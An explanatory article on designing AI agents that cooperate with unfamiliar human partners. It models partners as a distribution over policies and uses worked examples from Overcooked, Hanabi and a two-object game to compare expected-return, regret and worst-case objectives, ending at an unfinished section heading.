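# Modelling human partners as a distribution over policies

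## Cooperating with a partner whose behaviour is not known in advance

An artificial agent cooperates with a person when the two act in the same environment and succeed or fail together, as when a robot and a householder carry a sofa or a program and a player are on the same side of a card game. Designing the agent would be a planning problem if the designer could also write the person's instructions, but the agent meets people it has never worked with, who have their own habits. A common formulation treats the person as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, drawn from a population distribution D over the ways people behave. Nobody knows D, and recordings of people doing the task are usually few. In place of D, researchers have used models fitted to recordings, theories of human choice, or large sets of artificial partners. Some instead design the agent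 for the worst-case partner, and others doubt that a fixed D exists.

Throughout, the agent (called the ego or focal agent in some papers) is the system whose behaviour the designer chooses, and the partner is the other member of the team.

### The ad hoc teamwork problem

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005, and credits the formal definition to *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010). The 2010 paper gives the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers rush to help. They all want the same thing, but none of them knows who has a phone, who has trained in first aid or who can run fast, and they do not all speak the same language. The paper challenges other researchers to build a single agent that can work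 efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which every member of the team can contribute. The agent's designers cannot retrain the teammates, which may be old programs that nobody can alter any more, or the work of another group.

The paper also gives a procedure for comparing two candidate agents. The tester draws a task, then draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, accepting only teams whose expected score meets a minimum. The tester removes one member at random, puts each candidate in turn in the vacant place, and records the team's score. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for that pool and those tasks. A different pool could reverse the ranking, and Stone and colleagues assume that the candidates know the pool in advance, though not which of its members they will get. Modern methods also commonly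 assume some knowledge of the teammates during training, so Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, prefer to call them "uncontrolled" rather than "unknown". A pool with random draws is already a distribution over partners. A tester can assemble such a pool from software agents, but building one that represents people requires finding out how people behave.

### States, observations and policies

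The usual model of the shared task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for any number of players. With one agent *i* and one partner *j*, and with a discount factor added, it is the tuple

$$\langle S,\; A^i, A^j,\; P,\; r,\; \Omega^i, \Omega^j,\; O,\; \gamma,\; T \rangle .$$

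*S* is the set of states, where a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. At each step the agent picks an action $a^i$ from $A^i$ while the partner picks $a^j$ from $A^j$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next. Both players receive the same reward, $r(s, a^i, a^j)$, and this shared reward is what makes the task cooperative. Neither player need see the state. The agent receives an observation $o^i$ from $\Omega^i$ and the partner an observation $o^j$ from $\Omega^j$, and $O(o^i, o^j \mid a^i, a^j, s')$ is the probability of that pair. An episode lasts *T* steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that an episode $\tau$ has the return

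$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^i_t, a^j_t).$$

A Dec-POMDP is a Dec-MDP when every pair of observations that can occur together uniquely determines the state. Two people who each see a different half of a room are in this position, because their combined observations cover the whole room.

A policy is memoryless if its action probabilities depend only on the latest observation, $\pi(a \mid o_t)$. It is history-dependent if they depend on everything the player has seen and done so far, $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ with $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which two players shift bulky objects through narrow passages, uses memoryless policies. These are convenient but exclude much human behaviour that requires memory, such as losing patience after the third collision or noticing that the agent always goes left. Oliehoek,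 Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) point out in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* that even a learning algorithm is a history-dependent policy, because it turns a history into action probabilities.

Write $J(\pi^i, \pi^j)$ for the expected return when the agent follows $\pi^i$ and the partner follows $\pi^j$. The best response to a partner is the policy, or the set of equally good policies, with the highest expected return beside that partner:

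$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi^j) = \arg\max_{\pi^i} J(\pi^i, \pi^j).$$

*Who Needs to Know?* (2023) uses this function to sort partners into classes, where the best responses to every partner in a class are the same. If the same behaviour is best with two people who walk at different speeds and hold their tools differently, an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. So how much an agent must learn about people depends on the task as well as on the people.

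### The partner as part of the environment

Suppose for a moment that the designer knows the partner's policy. Then the partner stops being a second decision-maker and becomes one more source of chance in the agent's surroundings. The simplest case has a memoryless partner whose observation is a function of the state, $o^j(s)$, as in the model of Kang and colleagues. The agent faces the transition probabilities

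$$P_{\pi^j}(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^j} \pi^j\big(a^j \mid o^j(s)\big)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j),$$

and the same weighted sum over the partner's actions turns the shared reward into a reward that depends only on the state and the agent's own action. Imagine an agent and a person who approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The person waits with probability 0.8 and walks on with probability 0.2. If the agent walks on, it gets through when the person waits and bumps into the person otherwise. From the agent's side, this is a doorway that works four times in five.

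A history-dependent partner takes more bookkeeping, because its next action depends on things that are not in the state. Oliehoek and colleagues add them. The enlarged state is the pair $\langle s, h^j \rangle$ of the original state and the partner's history, and the transition probabilities become

$$\bar P\big(\langle s', (h^j, a^j, o'^j)\rangle \mid \langle s, h^j\rangle, a^i\big) = \pi^j(a^j \mid h^j)\; P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j) \sum_{o'^i} O(o'^i, o'^j \mid a^i, a^j, s').$$

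The probability of what the partner observes next is a sum of products, each multiplying the probability of the partner's choice by the probability of the world's response to both actions. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-agent version of the model, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the state and the partner's history. The number of possible histories multiplies with every step. Oliehoek and colleagues compare the task to carrying a table with somebody while reasoning about how that person's brain works, and call the approach infeasible in general. One remedy is to give the modelled partner a compact internal memory instead of its full history.

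Fixing the partner's policy can make the problem much easier to solve. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more players in a Dec-POMDP is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the partner is fixed and memoryless and the agent sees the whole state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time.

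All of this requires knowing $\pi^j$. A designer can guess it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), where they built a learned model of a person into the dynamics of a game. Or the designer can admit the uncertainty and, like Kang and colleagues, look for the policy with the highest expected return over D.

### Why a wrong guess costs more in cooperation

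Programs trained only against other programs have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft. Their predictions about human opponents must often have been wrong, but this did little harm. Carroll and colleagues explain why with a pair of two-move games.

In the competitive game, the agent chooses left or right, then the person does, and the person wants the agent's reward to be low. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly, so it goes right, expecting the person to go left and leave it with 3. The person mistakenly goes right, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both want the reward to be high. The agent again assumes perfect play and goes left, expecting the person to choose the move worth 8. The person makes a mistake here too, and the team gets 1, the worst result in the game.

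This asymmetry between competition and cooperation is general. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's reward when it plays *a* and the other player answers *b*. An agent that assumes a perfect opponent expects a reward of $\min_b u(a,b)$, so if the opponent plays differently, the reward can only stay the same or rise. An agent that assumes a perfect partner expects $\max_b u(a,b)$, so if the partner plays differently, the reward can only stay the same or fall.

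Teams that mixed people with programs trained by similar methods had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which looks like contrary evidence. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those teams did well because of the programs' individual skill. That seems plausible, since a strong enough player can win many team games without coordinating much. For the same reason, a team's score alone does not measure cooperation.

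### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most experiments on the problem use one of two games. One is Overcooked, a video game about cooks in an awkward kitchen, which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls one of the most widely used tests of cooperation with new partners. In the simplified version by Carroll and colleagues, two cooks move on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, fill a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. There are five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has an advantage in a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, they must travel around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, they do better to pass onions over the counter than to carry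 them around it.

In a typical failure, one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The person is near both the plates and the finished soup, but because of the layout, the best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to deliver the soup. Most people would reach for a plate instead. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will fetch the onion, so it also reaches for a plate, and nobody adds the onion to the pot.

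In the original Overcooked environment, both cooks see the whole kitchen. Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) considered it seriously flawed as a test and wanted one in which high returns require coordination. Their version, *OvercookedV2*, limits how far each cook can see, gives one cook information that the other lacks, and randomises the starting positions.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everybody's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed it as a research problem. The 50 cards come in five colours with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team builds one stack per colour in rank order, for a perfect score of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens,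 and a discard recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game, and under the published rules the team then scores 0. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) lets such a team keep its points, so Hanabi scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

Two Hanabi players could name every card in both hands if they pooled their views. The game therefore satisfies the Dec-MDP condition, provided the next draw from the deck is treated as chance rather than as a hidden part of the state. It is still hard because the players are not allowed to pool their views. Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content. For example, a player who points out a single red card usually means that it is safe to play.

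### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

The standard way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which the learning algorithm controls both players and searches for the pair of policies that maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Hu and colleagues show what goes wrong with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they get its value, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Under self-play, the two players settle on one of the nine, determined by chance during training, and collect 1 every time. If two players from separate training runs are then paired, each having settled on a random one of the nine, they match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger could also single out, but self-play does not choose it because its reward is lower.

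A choice like this is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both sides follow it. Driving on the left is another. Cross-play measures how far a policy depends on its conventions. It pairs players that did not train together and averages over who takes which role. For joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ from separate runs, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\,\big].$$

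Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the best learning method of the time, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with (self-play), but only 2.52 when paired with one another (cross-play). In one mismatched pair, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the player who gave it and "play your second card" to the player who received it. Adding a training exercise in which the agents predicted whether their own cards were playable raised the cross-play average to 17.65. The self-play average barely changed, at 24.09, so it gave little indication of how much better the agents had become at working with unfamiliar partners.

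*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models share conventions, as might be expected since they learn from human text. In its guessing game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light without losing points. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a net 5. Without an agreement about what the light means, a guess earns 0 points on average, so removing the wall is better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro defaulted to using the light to mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 defaulted to using it to mean dog. Teams of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. It removed the wall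 in about 5% of games, down from 75%, and in the rest it switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw. Some smaller models found the safe strategy, and results with newer ones were mixed. The question is still in dispute, since another paper from the same month is titled *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026).

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with independently trained partners at the first meeting. In the strict form that Hu and colleagues study, the designers may agree beforehand on a general learning rule, and each side can count on the other having followed it. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) contrast zero-shot coordination with ad hoc teamwork, where teammates may come from any training method, and they place human partners in the second group. People have not agreed to a learning rule, but they do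 not choose their actions at random either. Regular players on one Hanabi website share a published collection of conventions, which they mix and adapt as they play. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners, who have no such list, point out playable cards in their first game, and that they confidently play cards they can only partly identify, reasoning that a teammate must have had some purpose in mentioning them.

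## What maximising expected return over a population rewards

A designer who does not know which person the agent will meet can still aim for an agent that does well on average over everyone it might meet. Kang and colleagues write the aim as

$$\pi^i_\star = \arg\max_{\pi^i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^j \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi^i,\pi^j)}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

A person with policy $\pi^j$ is first drawn at random from the population *D*. The agent and that person then play an episode $\tau$, which depends on their random choices and on randomness in the environment. The inner expectation, $J(\pi^i,\pi^j)$, averages over episodes with one partner, and the outer expectation averages $J$ over partners. The person keeps the same policy until the episode ends, and much of this section follows from that.

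Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, a method that trains an agent against artificially generated teammates, divide *D* into two parts. One is a set $\Pi$ of teammates the agent may meet, and the other is a distribution $\psi$ that gives the probability of meeting each of them:

$$\max_{\pi^i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^j \sim \psi(\Pi)}\big[J(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big].$$

The division is useful because a designer may fail to think of how some people behave, or may know every kind of behaviour but misjudge how common each one is. Wang and colleagues also require every teammate in $\Pi$ to be competent, meaning that the teammate and its best response together reach an expected return of at least some threshold *K*.

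The two papers also differ about memory. The agent of Kang and colleagues is memoryless. Wang and colleagues assume memoryless teammates but give the agent the whole history of states and actions, because it needs this history to tell one type of teammate from another. The formula is the same, but the maximum now ranges over a much larger set of policies. (Practice is looser than the definition: one of the methods that Kang and colleagues test is a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.)

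### Two objects, two rounds

A footnote in the ROTATE paper describes a one-step task in which two players each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if the objects differ. A two-round version shows the value of memory. In each round, the agent and the partner simultaneously pick object A or object B, and the team scores 1 if the picks differ. Both objects then go back on the table, so the second round looks the same as the first. In the population, 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. There is no discounting.

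A memoryless agent picks B with probability *q*. Its expected score in a round is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which rises with *q*, so it should always pick B. This earns 0.7 per round and 1.4 per episode.

An agent with memory can also start with B, then stay with B if the partner took A or switch to A if the partner took B. The team scores 2 with an A-picker and 1 with a B-picker, which averages $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.7$. An agent given the partner's type at the start would score 2.0 every time.

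Now suppose an adaptive agent wrongly believes that most people are B-pickers. It starts with A, and its average is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.3$. That is less than the memoryless agent earns, so over two rounds adapting does not make up for a wrong belief about the population.

| Agent | Return with an A-picker | Return with a B-picker | Average over *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
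| Picks B, then adapts | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Picks A, then adapts | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Knows the partner's type | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Longer episodes favour adapting. Over *T* rounds, always picking B earns $0.7T$, starting with B and adapting earns $T - 0.3$, and starting with A and adapting earns $T - 0.7$. With ten rounds these come to 7, 9.7 and 9.3. The wrong belief about proportions lowers the adaptive agent's total return by 0.4 however long the episode lasts, and from three rounds onwards the misinformed adaptive agent beats the memoryless one.

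Leaving a type out altogether reduces the return more. A designer who doesn't know that B-pickers exist might build an agent that always picks B. That agent earns 7 over ten rounds and falls another 0.3 behind the well-informed adaptive agent with every further round. In a long interaction, then, including every kind of person in the set $\Pi$ matters more than getting the weights $\psi$ right. The example somewhat overstates this difference, because a single pick reveals the partner's type. Where people are harder to tell apart, wrong weights reduce the return for longer.

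Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, prove that in some problems a fixed memoryless policy falls arbitrarily far short of the best response when the partner's type is unknown. For example, over *T* rounds of the two-object game, a memoryless agent that picks B with probability *q* loses $T(1-q)$ points with a B-picker and $Tq$ points with an A-picker, compared with an agent that knows the type. At least one of these losses is $T/2$ or more, so the larger loss grows without limit as *T* grows. An adaptive agent never loses more than one point. In the paper's setting, which is motivated by virtual assistants, the agent sees what the user does after deployment but no longer receives rewards. The adaptive agent here could also work without rewards, since it needs only the partner's picks.

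### Averaging people into one memoryless policy

Consider a different population, in which everybody picks A with probability 0.7 and decides afresh in each round. Counting picks would not distinguish it from the original population, since 70% of picks are A in both. But the partner's first pick now carries no information about the second, and no agent can average more than 1.4, even one that knows the partner's policy exactly. (Such a partner would fail the competence requirement of Wang and colleagues for any *K* above 1.4, while the A-pickers and B-pickers would pass it for any *K* up to 2.) The populations differ only in how the two picks go together:

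| Partner's picks | Fixed habits (70% A, 30% B) | Fresh choice each round |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.21 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.21 |
| B, then B | 0.30 | 0.09 |

A designer who pools everyone's picks into one memoryless model, which picks A with probability 0.7, replaces the left column with the right one. An agent trained with this model learns to pick B every time, because the model gives it nothing to adapt to. When the agent is paired with real people who have fixed habits, it earns 1.4, as the model predicts, so the designer gets no sign that a better agent would have earned 1.7.

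A recent paper shows how easily the two populations can become confused on the page. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, describe the environment from the agent's side by averaging its transition probabilities over the partner population:

$$P_D(s' \mid s, a^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^j \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{a^j \sim \pi^j(\cdot \mid s)}\big[P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j)\big].$$

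This is correct for the first step, before the agent has seen the partner do anything. Applied at every step, it would describe a game in which a new partner replaces the last one at each move. Their method avoids this mistake. Training selects one partner per episode, they state that the partner's policy stays fixed and hidden throughout, and their objective averages complete returns. But solving the averaged model as an ordinary Markov decision process would produce the agent that always picks B.

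Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction outside teamwork. Their paper, *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, studies planning when experts disagree about how an environment works, for example about whether controlling feral cats helps an endangered bird. They assume that one expert's model holds for the whole episode, unlike earlier work in which the true model could change at every step.

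### A mixture of policies as a single policy with memory

Averaging people into a single policy loses nothing, provided that the policy has a memory. This follows from a theorem in game theory that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. A player using a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and sticks to it, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. Kuhn showed that for players who remember everything they have seen and done, each mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural one.

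Suppose the population contains policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$ in proportions $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_m$. Let

$$W(h_t) = \sum_{k} \mu_k \prod_{u<t} \pi_k(a_u \mid h_u)$$

be the weight of the population behind the partner's choices so far, where $h_t$ is the partner's history. At the start no choices have occurred, so $W(h_0) = 1$. Now define a single policy

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h_t) = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k \Big[\prod_{u<t} \pi_k(a_u \mid h_u)\Big]\, \pi_k(a \mid h_t)}{W(h_t)} .$$

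It behaves like an average member of the population, but the average gives more weight to those members who would probably have acted as the partner has acted so far. For the action $a_t$ that the partner takes, the numerator is the next weight, $W(h_{t+1})$. The probability that $\bar\pi$ makes a whole sequence of choices is therefore

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{W(h_{t+1})}{W(h_t)} = \frac{W(h_T)}{W(h_0)} = W(h_T),$$

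since everything in between cancels. $W(h_T)$ is also the probability that a randomly selected member of the population makes those choices in response to the same observations. The environment's own probabilities are the same in both cases, so every possible episode is equally likely with $\bar\pi$ as with a random person, whatever the agent does. If $W(h_t)$ is zero, the history cannot occur and $\bar\pi$ may do anything there.

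In the two-object game, $\bar\pi$ picks A with probability 0.7 in the first round and repeats its choice in the second. No agent could distinguish this single hypothetical partner from one drawn at random from the original population.

Bovy and colleagues give the construction for policies that never randomise, which removes every policy that would have acted differently by now and redistributes the probability among the rest. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, extend it to populations whose members do randomise, as people surely do. They assume that each player's policy is drawn independently. This doesn't matter with a single partner, but a team might include two partners from the same club, whose habits are evidence about each other's. Replacing each of them with a separate average would lose that evidence.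 Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the teammates as one joint policy.

Kuhn's theorem requires a player with perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is both necessary and sufficient for the equivalence. *Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (2026) describes how, without perfect recall, a random draw made before play can produce patterns that no set of separate rules can reproduce if those rules use only part of the past.

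The two-object game shows that a single model of a varied population needs memory, even if no individual in the population uses any. Suppose a memoryless model of the partner picks A with probability $p_1$ in the first round and $p_2$ in the second. People with fixed habits never switch, so the model must have $p_1(1-p_2) = 0$ and $(1-p_1)p_2 = 0$. Both hold only if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0 or both 1, and then the model describes a population with just one type of person.

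### Playing against a hidden partner type

If the population is equivalent to one fixed policy with memory, the agent again faces a single-agent problem with the partner as part of the environment. If the partner types are memoryless, the environment doesn't need to track the partner's whole history. The designer instead adds the partner's type *k* to the state, where it stays constant for the episode and the agent cannot see it. Bovy and colleagues do the same with the identity of the expert whose model is true.

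The agent then keeps a belief $b(k)$, the probability that it assigns to each type. The belief starts at the population proportions $\mu_k$. If the agent sees the state and the partner's actions, each action $a^j$ changes the belief according to Bayes' rule:

$$b'(k) = \frac{b(k)\, \pi_k(a^j \mid o^j(s))}{\sum_l b(l)\, \pi_l(a^j \mid o^j(s))} .$$

The highest expected return obtainable from step *t* onwards is

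$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a^i} \sum_k b(k) \sum_{a^j} \pi_k(a^j \mid o^j(s)) \Big[ r(s,a^i,a^j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a^i,a^j)\, V_{t+1}(s',b') \Big],$$

with $V_T = 0$. A policy that achieves this maximum is called Bayes-optimal. It does as well as possible on average for an agent that knows *D* but not which member of *D* it has met. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the agent. A learning algorithm that really did maximise expected return, over policies with enough memory, would arrive at a policy that performs as well as if it used the rule.

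How much the agent adapts depends on how clearly people's actions reveal their type. Suppose A-pickers and B-pickers follow their habit only 90% of the time. After the partner picks B once, the probability that they are a B-picker rises from 0.30 to about 0.79, so the agent switches to A. It earns 1.48 on average, compared with 1.32 for always picking B and 1.8 for an agent that knows the type. If people follow their habit only 60% of the time, one B raises the probability to just 0.39. The partner's next pick is still slightly more likely to be A, so the Bayes-optimal agent picks B again.

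Bayes-optimal play can include actions that would be wrong if the agent knew its partner's type, whatever that type was. The earlier example of people with perfectly fixed habits shows this if a third object, C, is added to the table. No partner ever takes C, and the team earns 0.8 if the agent does. An agent that knew its partner's type would never pick C, because it could always score 1. An agent that doesn't know the type expects only 0.7 from B in the first round, so it should take C, watch what the partner picks, and score 1 in the second round, for a total of 1.8 with every partner.

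The AdaptPool method of Ghosh and colleagues would miss this. It stores a best response for each type seen in training, estimates the current partner's type from observed actions, and plays the stored response for the nearest type. None of the stored responses uses C. Ghosh and colleagues separated the estimate from the choice of action so that they could prove a bound on the agent's shortfall. If similar types have similar rewards and behave similarly, the shortfall is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the estimation error $\varepsilon$ and one to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The second term vanishes if the partner's actions have no effect on what happens next. The bound is useful once the estimate is good, but hedging is useful earlier, in the first moments with a stranger, when the estimate is still poor.

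Maximising expected return also rewards experiments. In the two-object game the partner reveals a habit whatever the agent does, but in a kitchen the agent might have to leave an onion on the counter to find out whether the partner will collect it. The test takes a few seconds and is worthwhile if the answer improves the rest of the episode enough to make up for them. What the agent learns about a partner has no value after the episode ends, because each episode has a newly sampled partner. A designer who wants a household robot to spend its first week learning a family's habits therefore has to treat the whole stay as one episode.

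The best response also depends on the population's faults. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with the lever game. If the population consists of self-play agents that have each settled on one of the nine levers worth 1, the best response is to guess among those nine. Picking the 0.9 lever would earn nothing, since no agent in the population picks it. The researchers object that the teammates' policies may themselves be bad at coordination, and a best response has to adapt to them anyway. This is less of a defect when the partners are people, because the designer cannot retrain them, but it becomes serious when artificial partners stand in for people during training.

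### Expected return and expected regret

The regret of an agent with a given partner is the return it missed, compared with that partner's best response:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^i,\pi^j) = J\big(\mathrm{BR}(\pi^j),\pi^j\big) - J(\pi^i,\pi^j).$$

Regret looks like a fairer measure than return, since it does not blame the agent for a partner with whom nobody could do well. For an average over a fixed population, however, the choice makes no difference. Taking expectations on both sides gives

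$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi^j),\pi^j)\big]}_{C} - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[J(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big].$$

The term *C* depends on the population and the task but not on the agent's policy, so any policy that maximises the last term also minimises the expected regret. Wang and colleagues give the same argument. In the two-object game *C* is 2.0, so the average returns of 1.4, 1.7 and 1.3 correspond to average regrets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, which rank the agents in the same order. The best agent still has a regret of 0.3 because it doesn't know the partner's type in the first round, and no policy can avoid this.

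The argument works because the subtraction happens inside an average. It fails if the designer optimises for the worst partner instead, because each partner has its own maximum return $J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi^j),\pi^j)$ and there is no common constant to remove. For example, if the B-pickers are clumsy and drop their object half the time, scoring 0 for that round, even the best response to one averages only 1.0 per episode. An agent that starts with B with probability *q* and then adapts has an expected return of $1+q$ with an A-picker and $1 - q/2$ with a clumsy B-picker.

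- The average over the population is $1 + 0.55q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The agent should start with B.
- The lower of the two returns is $1 - q/2$, which is highest at $q = 0$. To protect the worst return, the agent should start with A.
- The regrets are $1 - q$ and $q/2$. The larger of them is smallest at $q = 2/3$, where both equal one third. To limit the worst regret, the agent should randomise.

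So three reasonable criteria select three different agents for the same people. Randomising is typical of worst-case criteria. When the population is known, there is always a best policy that never randomises, but Bovy and colleagues give a small example in which the only optimal worst-case policy is a coin flip. Wang and colleagues train their agent to minimise worst-case regret, on the grounds that nobody knows $\Pi$ or $\psi$, so the equivalence motivates their method but does not apply to it.

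The equivalence also fails when scores are normalised. Researchers often divide the return with each partner by that partner's ceiling, so that 1 means "as good as possible with this person". One reason to do this is that one extra soup in Overcooked is a large improvement with a beginner who can manage two and a small one with an expert who can manage ten. But dividing by the ceiling has the same effect on the choice of policy as changing the population, because a partner with half the ceiling now counts twice as much. Suppose that clumsy B-pickers make up 60% of people and A-pickers 40%. Starting with B earns 1.1 on average and starting with A earns 1.0, so B is better on raw return. After normalising, the averages are 0.7 for B and 0.8 for A, so A is better.

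Wang and colleagues state their objective in raw returns but report returns normalised against estimated ceilings. They estimated the ceilings by training a best response to each of the 9 to 13 test teammates per task. Their agent had the highest normalised average on five of their six tasks. It also led on those five in raw and worst-case returns, so their comparison does not depend on the choice of score, though other comparisons might.

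### Returns for people in the minority

The agent that earns 1.7 on average gives A-pickers a return of 2.0 and B-pickers a return of 1.0. The objective does not penalise this gap. An agent that tossed a coin for its first pick would give everybody 1.5, but it would rank lower because its expected return is 0.2 less.

The best first pick depends only on which group is larger, so B-pickers get 1.0 whether they are 1% of the population or 49%. At 51% they get 2.0, and the A-pickers get 1.0.

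Comparing averages can also understate how much a change of agent matters to some people. The average rises from 1.4 with the memoryless agent to 1.7 with the adaptive one, which looks like a moderate improvement. But the return for A-pickers stays the same, while the return for B-pickers, whom the agent's first guess does not fit, rises from 0 to 1.0. B-pickers got nothing with the memoryless agent because it reached for the same object as they did in every round.

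That benefit depends on the agent noticing that they are different. In the population where people follow their habit only 60% of the time, the Bayes-optimal agent picks B in both rounds whatever it sees. It gets 1.2 with people who lean towards A and 0.8 with people who lean towards B, although it could have got 1.2 with either group. Two rounds are too few for the agent to adapt to people who differ slightly from the majority, but more rounds would eventually give it enough evidence to treat them differently.

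A safe option can remove the inequality, but the agent chooses it only if it raises the average return. If object C is worth 0.8, the agent takes C first and everybody gets 1.8. If C is worth 0.65, the agent takes B instead. The A-picking majority then gets 2.0 rather than 1.65, a gain of 0.35, and the B-picking minority gets 1.0 rather than 1.65, a loss of 0.65. The average is 0.05 higher than it would be with C.

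A designer who dislikes this outcome can give the minority more weight in *D* than its share of the population, or adopt one of the worst-case criteria. At the least, a tester can report results for each partner separately. Wang and colleagues do this in an appendix, where their agent's improvement over other methods is spread fairly evenly across the test teammates. A designer who is content with the average still has to decide whether to weight people or sessions equally in *D*. If sessions are weighted equally, somebody who uses the system every day counts thirty times as much as somebody who uses it once a month, and the B-pickers could be a majority of the people and still get the worse first pick.

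## Estimating the population from recordings of people

However a designer weights people, the habits themselves have to come from somewhere, and the most direct source is a recording of people doing the task. If *n* people drawn from *D* have the policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$, the designer can replace the average over the population with the average over the sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^j \sim D}\big[J(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J(\pi^i,\pi_k).$$

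For any given agent, the approximation tends to improve as *n* grows, and the designer does not need a theory of why people act as they do.

This is an advantage because much of what people do, like driving on the left, does not follow from the reward, so a designer can observe it but could hardly calculate it. Kang and colleagues compared human pairs with agents that had learned from reward alone. On a map where each player starts beside a medium-sized object, the agents usually went straight for it, while human pairs often carried two small objects first and then came back to move a medium one together. On another map, several opening moves were equally good. The agents wandered until one grabbed something, but in human pairs one player tended to lead and the other followed at once.

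Nobody observes a policy $\pi_k$ directly. The designer has a few minutes of one person's actions, and reinforcement learning needs far more practice than that. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained their agents for 100 to 150 million steps per kitchen in Overcooked, but for one kitchen they had only 15 recordings of about 1,200 steps each. A model therefore has to stand in for the person during training, and the result depends on how well that model represents people.

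### Cloning players in Overcooked

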